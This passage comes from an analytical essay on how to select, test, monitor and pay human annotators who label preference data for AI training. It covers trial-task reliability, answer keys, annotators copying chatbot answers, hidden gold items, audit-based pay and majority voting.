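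*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that covered only part of the work. The project needed people to check multiple-choice questions about recorded conversations. In a replica of one live task, applicants read an excerpt and chose what a speaker believed, wanted or felt. They needed a score of 80%. The checkers then worked on these questions and on a second kind, which described a speaker's state of mind and asked how the conversation would continue.

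The checkers' agreement was .88 to .92 on the first kind of question and .45 to .68 on the second, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers kept 83% of the first kind and 54% of the second. They had made the second kind hard on purpose, so the lower agreement doesn't mean they had picked the wrong people. But they couldn't have used their trial to identify who would be good at the second kind.

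Writing and judging also need separate trials. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired one group to write questions for *QuALITY*, a set of reading-comprehension questions about texts of several thousand words, and another group to check them. Would-be writers studied a tutorial and wrote 10 questions about a new passage, which three of the researchers graded. Would-be checkers answered 10 existing questions and judged the quality of each. Under Anthropic's approach, good writers would have become checkers without being tested on checking.

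### Fixing the answer key

Several judges should label each trial item separately before they discuss it, since a junior colleague who has heard the team leader's answer may repeat it. If each judge has an 80% chance of getting a difficult factual item right, the majority of three independent judges will be right about 90% of the time, and the majority of five about 94%. On a trial of 20 such items, the expected number of errors in the answer key falls from four with one judge to about two with three judges and about one with five. The gain will be smaller if the judges tend to make the same mistakes, as three people without chemistry degrees might on a chemistry item.

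Meta collected answers from different team members before giving applicants its third test, although *Llama 2* doesn't report how the team settled disagreements. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), a project on marking errors in machine-written text, seven in-house annotators marked the same 12 examples. The researchers used five of these to test applicants and mixed the other seven into each worker's live batch of 32. They could then check the live work on items the workers hadn't seen in the test, but the same seven people had set the standard for both, so any habits they shared would have inflated the correlation between workers' test scores and their later scores.

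Another approach starts with a small group of annotators who agree closely with experts and gradually adds others who meet the same standard. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, calls these annotators "super-raters". Together they could label far more trial items than a few experts could. But because the method selects people for agreeing with the first experts, those experts' mistakes or odd preferences could spread through the whole group.

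### Hard items and ambiguous items

Judges may split over an item because it is hard or because it has no right answer. Suppose five people compare two responses about whether a patient can safely take two drugs together. Three notice that one response gets a dangerous interaction wrong, and two miss it. Another five compare two short stories and also split three to two. After everyone has looked up the drugs, all five judges of the medical item will probably agree, but the judges of the stories may still disagree after a long discussion. A second private vote, taken after the judges have seen the evidence, separates hard items from those with no right answer.

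Hard items with a settled answer are the most useful for measuring skill, because careful novices miss them and good annotators don't. Ambiguous items can test whether applicants notice that there isn't a clear answer. Pang and colleagues deliberately included two ambiguous questions in their 10-question trial for checkers. To pass, applicants had to identify at least one of them as ambiguous and recognize at least half of the clear questions as clear, so they couldn't pass by flagging everything as ambiguous. They also had to answer all but one of the clear questions correctly. Of the 148 people who completed the trial, 45 passed.

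A preference trial could do the same with a scale like NVIDIA's, which has no option for a tie. Applicants should rate whichever short story they prefer "slightly better" and the response that catches the drug interaction "much better." An applicant who always chooses "much better" would lose points on the stories, regardless of which one they preferred.

### Trying the task out first

Before using a trial to decide applications, the team should give it to some good current annotators and some newcomers. The team can then check, for each item, whether people who do well on the rest of the trial get that item right more often than people who do badly. If the best scorers keep missing an item, the answer key is probably wrong. Pang and colleagues reviewed their questions carefully but discovered only later that one of the supposedly clear ones was ambiguous, and they dropped it from the scoring.

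A pilot can also show that the guidelines are at fault. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset about harmful chatbot responses, reports that researchers and annotators disagreed over whether a harmless response also had to be correct, and over how a chatbot should handle topics such as gun control. The researchers concluded that they had defined "harmful" too simply. After they changed their approach, agreement rose by about 15%. They also required annotators to match the research team's answers on at least 90% of a test. A team that sets such a high mark before fixing its definitions will reject people for failing to guess what it meant.

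### How many items a trial needs

OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so it is reasonable to imagine a pool of applicants whose true accuracy averages .72. True accuracy here means the share of matches with the key that a person would achieve on an endless supply of similar items. Suppose that it has a standard deviation of .06, so that about two-thirds of applicants fall between .66 and .78. The reliability of a trial with $n$ items is then roughly

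$$\frac{.06^2}{.06^2 + .72 \times .28/n}$$

The second term in the denominator is the variation due to chance, which shrinks as the trial gets longer. The table assumes six minutes per item and a pass mark of 75%, rounded up to a whole item.

| Items | Hours | Reliability | Highest possible validity | Chance that someone at .80 fails | Chance that someone at .70 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
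| 20 | 2 | .26 | .51 | 20% | 42% |
| 50 | 5 | .47 | .69 | 19% | 22% |
| 200 | 20 | .78 | .88 | 3% | 7% |

With 20 items and a pass mark of 15, the trial rejects one in five excellent annotators and admits two in five mediocre ones. With 50 items and a pass mark of 38, it admits far fewer mediocre annotators but rejects almost as many excellent ones, partly because the pass mark is 76% rather than 75%. With a pass mark of 37, it would reject only 11% of the excellent annotators but admit 33% of the mediocre ones.

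These results depend heavily on how much applicants differ in true accuracy. Twenty items would give a reliability of .50 if the standard deviation of true accuracy were .10, as it might be after an open call to the public, but .08 if it were .03, as it might be among people who had already passed several screens. A pilot can show which case applies. Suppose scores on 50 items have a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points, and chance alone would produce one of about 6.3. Subtracting the squares (8.7² − 6.3²) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 6 points for true accuracy.

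The same arithmetic can be applied to published screens. Meta's third test required 27 correct answers out of 31. An applicant whose true rate of agreement with Meta's team was .90 would have had about an 81% chance of passing, and one at .80 about a 23% chance. At .73, the rate at which OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another, the chance would have been about 5%. So Meta's questions were probably clearer than everyday comparisons, unless Meta was willing to reject nearly everyone.

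Pang and colleagues used only eight clear questions, so a weak reader could do well on them by luck. Someone with a true accuracy of .75 would get at least seven right 37% of the time, although she would also have to pass the ambiguity rules. The researchers removed 11 workers for low accuracy during the project, about a quarter of the number who had passed.

### Why a trial task could beat the average work sample

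The highest possible validity in the table is the square root of the reliability, which is the correlation between applicants' trial scores and their true accuracy. If applicants went on to work exactly as they had in the trial, on the same mix of items and with the same standard for correct answers, their true accuracy would be their job performance. Chance would still affect their trial scores, so the validity of a 50-item trial could not exceed .69. A company that measured job performance with a 50-item audit would see a correlation of only .47, because chance affects the audit as well.

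This is far above the .33 that Sackett and colleagues report for work samples in ordinary jobs. A mechanic's test may cover gearboxes but not brakes, and the employer compares her score with a supervisor's opinion, which may also depend on whether she turns up on time and helps her colleagues. The .33 is adjusted for disagreement between supervisors, but not for the fact that they are rating a much broader job than the test covered. An annotator's trial can include nearly every part of the work, and the company can score both the same way.

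The .69 is an upper limit, because applicants may take more care in a test than on the job, or get outside help with it. If true accuracy in the trial and true accuracy on the job correlate only .48, the validity of a 50-item trial falls to .33, the same as for the average work sample in ordinary jobs. A trial task will therefore predict performance better than the average work sample only if most of the differences between applicants persist on the job.

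### Adding a longer second stage

An employer can reduce the cost of a longer test by giving it only to people who have passed a short one. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) did this in *A Needle in a Haystack* with Mechanical Turk workers who were to evaluate summaries of news and other documents. In the first stage, 200 workers studied definitions of six qualities, such as coherence and faithfulness to the document, and explained the task in their own words. They then judged summaries of three documents. The last document came with an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select specific answers. The check eliminated 62 workers, and only 26 made at most one mistake.

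The second stage tested endurance with 10 assignments that took about an hour in total. Each had a document and four summaries to rate from 1 to 10. Of the 26 who qualified, 19 started and 12 finished.

All 12 passed, because the only requirement was to finish. One had submitted most of the assignments faster than a person could read the documents, and had agreed poorly with the other 11 in the ratings. Zhang and colleagues already had 40 ratings from each person, so they could have made the whole screen more reliable at no extra cost by scoring this stage for quality as well as stamina.

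Their screen still greatly improved agreement. On a new task, the eight screened workers who finished it reached .53 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with .08 for 276 unscreened workers. But on a sample of 50 questions, the screened workers' ratings had a correlation of only .03 with experts' ratings. The margin of error ran from −.61 to .65, so the true figure could be quite high or even negative. OpenAI's GPT-4 model reached .83 on the same questions, so matching the experts was at least possible. A company that wants annotators to match its experts should test for that directly, because annotators who agree with one another may not agree with the experts.

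### Three ways to score the answers

*Raw agreement* is the share of an applicant's choices that match the key. It is easy to compute and explain, and OpenAI and Meta both used it for at least part of their screens. But it gives every mistake the same weight.

*Weighted agreement* gives more credit for items on which the judges agreed. A simple weight is the share of judges who chose the key's answer minus the share who chose the other answer, counted after their second vote. A unanimous item gets a weight of 1, a four-to-one item .6 and a three-to-two item .2. Suppose a 20-item trial has 10, 6 and 4 items of these kinds, for a maximum score of 14.4. Ana and Ben each match the key on 16 items, so both have a raw score of 80%. Ana's four misses are all on three-to-two items, which gives her a weighted score of 94%, while Ben's are all on unanimous items, which gives him 72%. Ben is the riskier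 hire because he missed items on which all the judges agreed.

Close calls also reveal very little about carelessness. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' model, about 25 items on which people split 70 to 30 distinguish a careful annotator from one who answers at random only as well as a single item on which people split 95 to 5. Weighting the items accounts for this, but weights based on five judges are rough. Weighting also makes sense only if the annotators' job is to match the judges.

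*Graded reasons* show how an applicant reached a choice. For example, a user asks whether a 90-minute train ride leaving at 9:40 will get her to an 11:00 meeting. Response A says yes, and Response B says that she will arrive at 11:10. An applicant who prefers B "because it is more concise" matches the answer key by luck, while one who writes "A is wrong, because 9:40 plus 90 minutes is 11:10" has checked the arithmetic. A grader could give 0 points for an irrelevant reason, 1 for a relevant but minor one and 2 for the reason that decides the matter. Graders shouldn't see applicants' names, and they shouldn't mark down clumsy prose unless the job requires polished writing.

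Grading is slow, however. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* relays a report that some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. If 30% of applicants passed, a company would have to test about 33,000 people to hire 10,000. At half an hour per applicant, grading would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

A reasonable compromise is to score everyone by weighted agreement and grade reasons only for applicants near the pass mark, where luck is most likely to decide the result. In the 50-item trial above, luck moves a typical score by about three items either way. Grading reasons only for applicants within three items of the pass mark would cut the reading by about half, which still leaves a lot to grade.

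### Feedback and pay

Applicants should get feedback on practice items before the scored part begins, so that newcomers aren't at a disadvantage. Pang and colleagues gave checkers only 45 seconds with a text to answer a question. The checkers' accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, and the researchers think people found better ways to search. Learning may not explain the whole rise, because some of the weaker workers had left by the last round and the questions had changed. Still, a single early score could badly underrate someone who was still learning the task.

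After the scored part, a company can tell applicants how they did on each type of item and explain one or two items that it no longer plans to use. That is enough for an applicant to learn, for example, that she missed factual errors but judged tone well. Publishing the whole answer key would make the trial useless for testing later applicants.

Applicants should also be paid for their time, whether or not they pass. Pang and colleagues paid would-be checkers $5, plus $5 if they passed, which comes to about $21 per successful applicant before Amazon's fees. They paid would-be writers $30 for about two hours, or about $50 per person hired. Zhang and colleagues spent $514 on both stages, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers. But they paid only $1 for the first stage, which they put at $2 an hour, far below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The low pay might be one reason so many workers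 failed the attention check in that stage. Unpaid time is a wider complaint in this industry. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers both unpaid training and unclear evaluation metrics.

Fair pay limits how long a trial can be. At $20 an hour, 50 items cost $100 per applicant, or about $330 per hire if 30% pass. That expense would have made sense for OpenAI, whose 40 or so contractors each ranked outputs for more than 800 prompts, but little sense for NVIDIA, whose average annotator made only 19 choices in the whole project.

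For a project like NVIDIA's, it is better to give a trial of about 20 items and treat the first paid work as its continuation. Pang and colleagues required at least 75% accuracy in every round, and when they removed someone, they discarded that person's answers from the round and had others redo them. Yadav and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates each annotator's skill from how often they agree with the others, and they asked their supplier to have work redone when someone's quality changed sharply. The company needs most of the items from this period labeled anyway, so the extra testing costs little unless the annotator turns out to be bad at the job.

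## Outside help during the test and lower effort after it

A trial task measures how well an applicant judges responses while a company is deciding whether to hire her. Her later labels may be worse than her trial answers, either because she works less carefully once she has the job or because she used a language model to complete the trial.

### Maximum and typical performance

Psychologists distinguish *maximum performance*, what a person can do when they know they are being tested, from *typical performance*, what they do on an ordinary day. In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli found that supermarket cashiers' speed and accuracy in a test were only weakly related to their everyday speed and accuracy. They argued that people try hard when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to concentrate only briefly. Differences in effort then shrink, so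 the scores mostly reflect ability. Everyday performance also depends on motivation, because people choose how hard to work.

In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson tested this explanation on a task somewhat like annotation. For 90 minutes, 138 people looked up prices on the websites of two computer retailers. They couldn't use the sites' search boxes, and they had to tell apart products with almost identical names, such as two Philips monitors whose model numbers differed by one letter. Eight others quit early because they found the work too boring or too strenuous. Under maximum-performance conditions, participants put in more effort, and their performance was more closely related to knowledge and skill and less closely related to effort.

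Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, pooled the research and estimated a correlation of .42 between the two kinds of performance. At that correlation, if 100 workers were split at the median on each, about 64 would be in the same half both times. Ability was more strongly related to maximum than to typical performance, so a reasoning test may predict an applicant's trial score better than it predicts her work in month three.

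If annotators' accuracy on the test correlates .42 with their everyday accuracy, the highest possible validity of a 50-item trial falls from .69 to .29. The correlation varied with the complexity of the task, the type of measure and the setting, but timing made little difference. The figure for annotation could therefore be a good deal higher or lower, and a company can estimate its own figure by comparing trial scores with later audits. Applicants in an endurance stage like Zhang and colleagues' still know they are being tested.

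Several features of annotation should widen the gap between effort on the test and effort on the job. The work is repetitive, annotators do it at home with no supervisor nearby, and many projects pay by the item. If an item pays $2 and takes six minutes to judge properly, a careful annotator earns $20 an hour, while one who skims and finishes in three minutes earns $40. Applicants don't have this incentive to skim during the test. Hourly pay removes the incentive, but it rewards people for working slowly.

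Even a modest loss of attention can cancel the benefit of good selection. Suppose an annotator matches the answer key on 80% of the items she reads, but guesses on a quarter of all items without reading them and gets half of those right. Her overall accuracy falls to 72.5% (.75 × .80 + .25 × .50), about the same as that of a mediocre annotator who reads everything.

### Questionnaires about carefulness and honesty

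If the problem is motivation, a company might test for it directly. Conscientiousness questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements such as "I always finish what I start". Sackett and colleagues' revised estimate of their validity is .19, or .25 when the questions are about behavior at work. At .19, about 56 of 100 hires would be in the same half, top or bottom, on both the questionnaire and job performance. In studies of how accurately people judge others, conscientiousness was unrelated to accuracy, though most of these were short laboratory studies.

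Integrity tests have a higher estimated validity, .31, though that estimate is uncertain. They also have a more obvious use here, because they are meant to predict rule-breaking such as secretly using a chatbot. Whether they predict it among annotators is an open question.

Applicants can usually see which answer the company wants on either kind of questionnaire. Exaggeration matters more when a company admits a smaller share of applicants. Suppose 20% of applicants exaggerate enough to raise their scores by one standard deviation, and are otherwise no different from the rest. If the company admits the top 10%, exaggerators will take about 55% of the places. An applicant could also ask a chatbot to answer as an ideal employee would. These questionnaires might help a company choose between two people with similar trial scores, but a low questionnaire score is a poor reason to reject someone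 who judged the trial items well.

### When a language model takes the test

An applicant working at home can paste a prompt and two responses into a chatbot and ask which is better. NVIDIA's guidelines forbid this, but a ban doesn't ensure compliance. According to International Business Times, OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI on work meant to train ChatGPT. The report shows that the practice exists but gives little indication of how common it is.

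The temptation to use a model during the test is strong because models are good at many of these tests, as GPT-4 was at rating summaries in Zhang and colleagues' study. Liu, Cai and colleagues tried an openly available reward model on six preference datasets. For most of the datasets, it matched the recorded choice on more than 90% of the items in the top tenth by model confidence.

In the 50-item trial with a pass mark of 38, a mediocre applicant with a true accuracy of .70 has a 22% chance of passing on her own. If she copies a model that matches the key 85% of the time, her chance rises to 97%. If 50 mediocre and 50 excellent people apply and everyone works alone, about 79% of those who pass will be excellent. If 20 of the mediocre applicants copy the model, that share falls to about 61%.

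Raising the pass mark would make this worse, because it would reject honest people faster than people who used the model. Grading written reasons no longer protects much against this either, since a chatbot can explain why a train arriving at 11:10 is too late for an 11:00 meeting.

A preference label is also harder to investigate than an essay. A click on "Response 1 is better" looks the same whoever made the decision, so a detector of machine-written text can check only the justification, and an annotator can copy the choice and write the justification herself. Even a fairly good detector would flag many innocent people. If 20% of applicants used a model, and the detector caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 5% of the others, one in five of the people flagged would be innocent.

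The company could instead run several popular models on the same items and check whether an applicant's choices match one model's suspiciously often. This might catch someone who copied every answer, but it would be much weaker against someone who asked for help only with the hard items. A high match could also mean that the applicant and the model were both right.

### Why copied labels are worse than guesses

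In most jobs, an employer might not care if a worker got the right result with a chatbot's help. In annotation, the company is paying to learn what people prefer. If annotators copy a chatbot, the reward model learns the chatbot's preferences, but those preferences are recorded as human.

Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer to a long one, but a popular chatbot picks the long one 90% of the time. If annotators copy the chatbot for 30% of the labels, the short answer will win only 45% of the recorded comparisons (.70 × .60 + .30 × .10), and the reward model will learn that people prefer the long answer. If the annotators had guessed at random on those labels instead, the short answer would have won 57%, and the reward model would still have learned the majority's preference, only more weakly.

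Developers already use model-generated preferences on purpose, as Chalkidis found, but a developer who knows which labels came from a model can give them less weight or check them against human ones. That check fails if annotators have secretly copied their labels from a model. A company that tested an automated judge against these "human" labels might be comparing the judge with itself, and would take the close agreement as proof that the judge matched human judgment.

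The harm from copying a chatbot also depends on what the company needs from the annotator. On a question about drug interactions, the chatbot's answer may be more accurate than hers, although the company loses an independent opinion. If her job is to represent the public on a contested political question, a copied answer doesn't give the company the public opinion it wanted from her.

### Supervised tests and live explanations

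The most direct remedy is to watch applicants take the test, at a test center or by webcam. Supervision can cost little compared with paying the applicants. If one person earning $20 an hour watches ten applicants through a five-hour trial, that adds $10 per applicant to the $100 each is paid. Test centers cost more and are impractical for a workforce like NVIDIA's, which is spread over 77 countries and regions. A webcam can miss a phone held out of view, and some honest applicants will object to a stranger watching them at home.

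Supervision also makes the trial less like the job. The more closely the company watches, the more it measures maximum performance. A supervised score is better evidence that the applicant can do the work herself, but it may predict less well how carefully she will work alone.

A cheaper plan is to let everyone take the trial at home and supervise a short retest for those who pass. A ten-item retest is too short. With a pass mark of 8, someone whose unaided accuracy is .70 has a 38% chance of passing, while an honest applicant at .85 has an 18% chance of failing.

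A live conversation about the trial reveals more in the same few minutes. The interviewer picks three of the applicant's choices, including a hard one, and asks why the applicant made each one. For the painkiller question, someone who did the work should be able to say that the dose was wrong and how she checked it. The interviewer can then change a detail and ask whether the applicant would still make the same choice, which is harder to prepare for. At ten minutes each, interviewing 10,000 people who had passed would take one person about ten months of full-time work.

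As with written reasons, the interviewer should ignore clumsy delivery. An automated interviewer like the one Katya met could ask the same questions for less money. But an applicant alone at her computer can show those questions to a chatbot too, so automating the interview brings back much of the problem of outside help.

### Hidden gold items

Gold items hidden among ordinary ones give annotators a reason to read every item, which makes their daily work a little more like a test.

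Liu, Cai and colleagues compared two kinds of check on Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Ninety people each chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were checks. For half the participants, the checks were ordinary-looking gold items with very clear answers. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both checks right.

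| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, among those who passed | Among those who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Visible instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking items separated people better, with a gap of 11 percentage points compared with 7. But on seven pairs, 11 points is less than one extra mistake per person. With only 45 people in each half, the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment didn't test judgment on close calls. Because everyone was offered the bonus, the experiment can't show whether it made anyone more careful.

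Two gold items are far too few to base anyone's pay on, since a person who guesses gets both right a quarter of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and about a hundred. They also warn that annotators can attack a system with too few. A small set is easy to exploit if annotators compare notes and notice which items keep coming back.

Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using a reward model to find candidate items by picking those with its most confident predictions. The bigger weakness is that these are the items a chatbot is most likely to get right, so an annotator who copies a chatbot's answers would look excellent.

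A company worried about copying needs a second set of gold items that careful people get right and popular models get wrong. An item might depend on an unusual house rule, or include a false citation that the models treat as real. An honest annotator who gets 60% of these items right would miss five in a row about once in 100 times, while someone copying the models would miss all five. These items are expensive because experts have to find and check them, and they stop working when the models improve or when annotators start pasting the guidelines into the chatbot.

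### Paying for audited quality

A company can also base pay on how annotators do on gold items. Liu, Wang and colleagues analyze this as a *principal-agent* problem, in which one party (the company) pays another (the annotator) for effort it can't see. The company announces a pay rule, and the annotator decides how attentive to be by weighing the extra money against the extra effort. The company expects this and picks the rule that benefits it most.

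They compare a fixed bonus for passing an audit with *linear pay*, which rises steadily with the audit score. Suppose the audit repeats 100 items. An annotator gives the same answer both times on 95% of the items she reads carefully and on 50% of the items she guesses. The company pays either $20 times the share of consistent answers, or a flat $20 if at least 90 answers are consistent.

| Share of items read carefully | Consistent answers | Expected linear pay | Expected bonus |
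|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | $19.00 | $19.77 |
| 90% | 90.5% | $18.10 | $12.97 |
| 80% | 86% | $17.20 | $3.12 |
| 60% | 77% | $15.40 | $0.01 |

The bonus gives someone at 80% a strong reason to improve, but someone at 60% almost no reason to move to 70%. Linear pay rewards every improvement equally, but at these rates an annotator who does a fifth more careful reading earns only $1.80 more. A company that used linear pay would have to make it rise much more steeply with the score.

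Long audits create another problem for the bonus. If the audit has enough items that a careful annotator nearly always passes, she can ease off until she is only just above the pass mark. Under either pay rule, the company does worse than it would if it could see her attention directly. With a bonus, this loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of audited items, and with linear pay it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Going from 25 audited items to 100 therefore cuts the loss to about 42% of its former size with a bonus and to 25% with linear pay. No pay rule shrinks the loss faster than linear pay. But these are rates for large audits, and they don't show which rule is better for an audit of 20 items. Liu, Cai and colleagues add that a bonus gives the company clearer control over the quality it gets.

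Liu, Wang and colleagues also found that if experts audit ordinary items, they need to check 100 to 500 per person to tell careful annotators from careless ones on three of the four datasets examined. For someone who labels 1,000 items a week, that means checking up to half her work every week, and the company might as well have the experts do the labeling.

Repeated items are much more informative than expert-checked items in their model. For an annotator who reads 80% of items carefully, one repeated item gives as much information as about 65 expert-checked items on which the public splits 70 to 30, or about one and a half on which it splits 95 to 5. These figures use their formula and the consistency rates above. The advantage depends on careful people repeating their answers as reliably on close calls as on easy ones. The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were less consistent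 on close calls. Annotators may also remember their first answer and repeat it without rereading the item.

The theory assumes that annotators dislike risk, which is reasonable for people who live on this income. If they didn't, linear pay could give the ideal result with any number of audited items. The theory also assumes that the company knows how much annotators dislike effort, which real companies can only guess. Most importantly, it assumes that an inattentive annotator chooses at random. Someone who always picks the longer response, or copies a chatbot that gives consistent answers, would pass nearly every repeat and collect the full payment. Liu, Wang and colleagues support the theory with calculations on existing datasets and simulations, which can't show how real annotators would try to beat the pay rule.

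### How far monitoring can replace selection

A company that can monitor annotators and pay them for good work might admit almost anyone and use the monitoring to identify careless ones, but this works only for annotators who stay. If one item in 20 were a hidden gold item, as in the American school tests, NVIDIA's average annotator would have seen about one before she finished. An OpenAI contractor with 800 prompts would have seen 40, enough to identify a careless annotator, but only after she had done much of the work. The company could have others redo her labels, but it would then pay for the same labels twice.

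Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe a way to monitor attention by pairing a response from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and tracking how often each person chooses the stronger one. If attentive people choose it 70% of the time, someone who clicks at random will choose it 50% of the time, and someone who pays attention half the time will choose it 60% of the time. The method needs no gold items or repeated questions, because it was designed for ordinary chatbot users, who choose their own prompts and can't be asked to answer the same question again. Cai and Li report that filtering out inattentive users' choices improved the models they trained on the rest.

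The method could work for hired annotators too, but it needs a lot of data. In this example, it takes about 240 choices to tell full attention from half attention with a 5% risk of error either way. The method also needs a good estimate of how often attentive people prefer the stronger model. If that figure were really 60%, the person who seemed to be paying attention half the time would be fully attentive. An annotator with unusual tastes could look careless, and one who copied a chatbot could look very attentive.

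All of these methods measure attention rather than skill. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' model, all fully attentive annotators are equally good. That is a reasonable assumption for judging which of two short stories people prefer, but not for chemistry, where someone who has never studied reaction mechanisms will miss the error however much the company pays her to look for it. A company can therefore pay for quality instead of using a questionnaire about conscientiousness, but it still needs to test annotators' knowledge of chemistry.

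Good monitoring may make the trial task more useful. In Klehe and Anderson's experiment, skill mattered more when everyone was trying hard. If hidden gold items and quality-based pay keep annotators trying hard, they should differ mostly in skill, which the trial measures best. A company with a stable workforce can therefore use a fairly short trial and spend more on audits. A company whose annotators leave after 19 choices has little time to monitor them, so it has to rely mainly on the trial and on making sure applicants take it themselves.

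## Setting the pass mark or adding more annotators per item

A company that scores applicants on a trial task has to decide how high a score to require. A stricter pass mark raises the average quality of the people admitted, but the company has to test more applicants to fill each place. Alternatively, it can admit weaker annotators, give each item to three of them, and keep the answer that most of them chose. Most employers don't have this option, because work such as repairing a gearbox can't be given to three people and decided by majority.

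### What a stricter pass mark gains

Psychologists estimate the benefit of a hiring test with a formula that Hubert Brogden derived in the 1940s and Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser later extended:

$$\text{gain per person admitted} = r \times \bar{z} \times SD$$

Here $r$ is the test's validity, $\bar{z}$ is the average test score of the people admitted, in standard deviations above the average applicant, and $SD$ is the standard deviation of job performance among applicants. Validity determines how much of an advantage on the test carries over to the job, so with a validity of .33, people who score one standard deviation above average on the test will, on average, be a third of a standard deviation above average at the work.

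Suppose applicants' accuracy averages 72%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and the trial has a validity of .33, the average for work samples in ordinary jobs. If the company admits the top 30% of applicants by test score, those admitted score an average of 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The gain in accuracy is .33 × 1.16 × 6, or 2.3 points, which raises the average to 74.3%. The table also shows the gain at a validity of .69, the upper limit for a 50-item trial, and is based on a testing cost of $100 per applicant.

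| Share admitted | Average test score of those admitted | Gain at a validity of .33 | Gain at a validity of .69 | Testing cost per person admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.6 points | 3.3 points | $200 |
| 30% | 1.16 | 2.3 points | 4.8 points | $333 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 3.5 points | 7.3 points | $1,000 |
| 2% | 2.42 | 4.8 points | 10.0 points | $5,000 |

An employer can admit far more applicants for the same gain in accuracy by improving the test than by raising the pass mark. Admitting 30% of applicants with a test whose validity is .69 raises accuracy as much as admitting 2% with a test whose validity is .33.

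Whether these gains are worth the money depends on how many items each annotator will judge. At a validity of .33, an annotator from the top 30% makes about 23 more correct choices over 1,000 items than an unselected one, and testing costs about $15 for each extra correct choice. Admitting only the top 10% adds another 12 correct choices, at about $57 each. If an annotator makes only 19 choices, the average for NVIDIA's annotators, even the 30% pass mark costs about $760 per extra correct choice.

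A strict pass mark also requires enough applicants. If 500 chemists apply and a project needs 150, the company can't admit only the top 10%. A long trial may drive away people who have other offers, and they may be some of the best applicants. If losing them lowered the remaining applicants' average accuracy from 72% to 70%, that would cancel most of the 2.3-point gain.

Selecting for one project can also take good people from another. Hunter and Hunter (1984), in *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance*, make this point about the national economy, where a capable person hired for one job is no longer available for another. A company that moves its best chemists from homework questions to drug-safety questions gains only if they make more difference there than they did on the homework questions.

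Some employers set a very low pass mark and treat everyone who passes alike. Hunter and Hunter estimated that ranking applicants on an ability test and hiring from the top was worth $15.61 billion a year in entry-level jobs in the US federal government, and that a low pass mark would lose 83% of that gain. The dollar figure relies on a validity of .53, which now looks too high, but the percentage doesn't depend on the test's validity. Suppose a company needs one applicant in ten, passes the top 80%, and chooses among them at random. The people it hires will average 0.35 standard deviations above the mean on the test, instead of the 1.75 it would get by hiring from the top, so it loses 80% of the gain. If the purpose is accuracy, a company with more passing applicants than places should admit the highest scorers first.

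### Pooling several annotators' answers

If three unselected annotators each have a 72% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right is

$$.72^3 + 3 \times .72^2 \times .28 = .81$$

The first term is the chance that all three annotators are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. The chance that the majority is right rises to 86% with five annotators and 90% with seven. To reach 81% with one label per item, a company using a trial with a validity of .69 would have to admit only the top 4% of applicants. With a validity of .33, it would need roughly the best applicant in 100,000.

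At $2 a label, adding two labels to each item costs $4 per item and yields about nine more correct answers per 100 items, or one for every $45 spent. This cost is the same however long the annotators stay. Admitting the top 30% of applicants on a test with a validity of .33 costs less per extra correct answer once each annotator judges more than about 320 items. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a project in which fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 4,000 or more each. Careful selection makes far more sense for a team like that than for one like NVIDIA's.

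A company can also combine the two methods. Three annotators who scored in the top 30% on a trial with a validity of .69 would reach 86%, the same as five unselected annotators.

A company can save money by asking for a third label only when the first two disagree. This always gives the same answer as a majority of three. In the example, the first two annotators agree 60% of the time, so the average item needs 2.4 labels instead of 3. *Minority Reports* (2025) analyzes a more elaborate scheme, in which a classifier decides which repeat labels to skip. Skipping labels this way can make the majority less reliable, so it saves money only if the company skips more labels than it has to add to keep the error rate the same.

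In practice, the benefit of extra annotators can run out quickly. Good, Nanis and Su (2014), in *Microtask Crowdsourcing for Disease Mention Annotation in PubMed Abstracts*, had 15 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualifying test highlight disease names in each of 589 summaries of medical papers. They compared the highlights with experts' using the F score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls with both missed diseases and false highlights. The score rose from .78 with one worker to .87 with more than seven, then stopped rising.

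One likely reason is that the workers had simpler instructions than the experts. The correct highlight for "early onset colorectal cancer" probably included "early onset" only if a medical vocabulary had an entry for it, and the workers, unlike the experts, had no access to that vocabulary. Fifteen people with the same incomplete instructions will tend to make the same mistake.

### Errors that annotators share

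Suppose annotators are right 85% of the time on four-fifths of the items, but only 20% of the time on the rest. The difficult items might depend on a badly explained house rule or contain a convincing false citation. Average accuracy is still 72%. A majority vote of three annotators is right on 94% of the ordinary items but only 10% of the difficult ones, for an overall accuracy of 77%. Adding more annotators raises this to at most about 80%, because a large group gets nearly all the ordinary items right and nearly all the difficult ones wrong.

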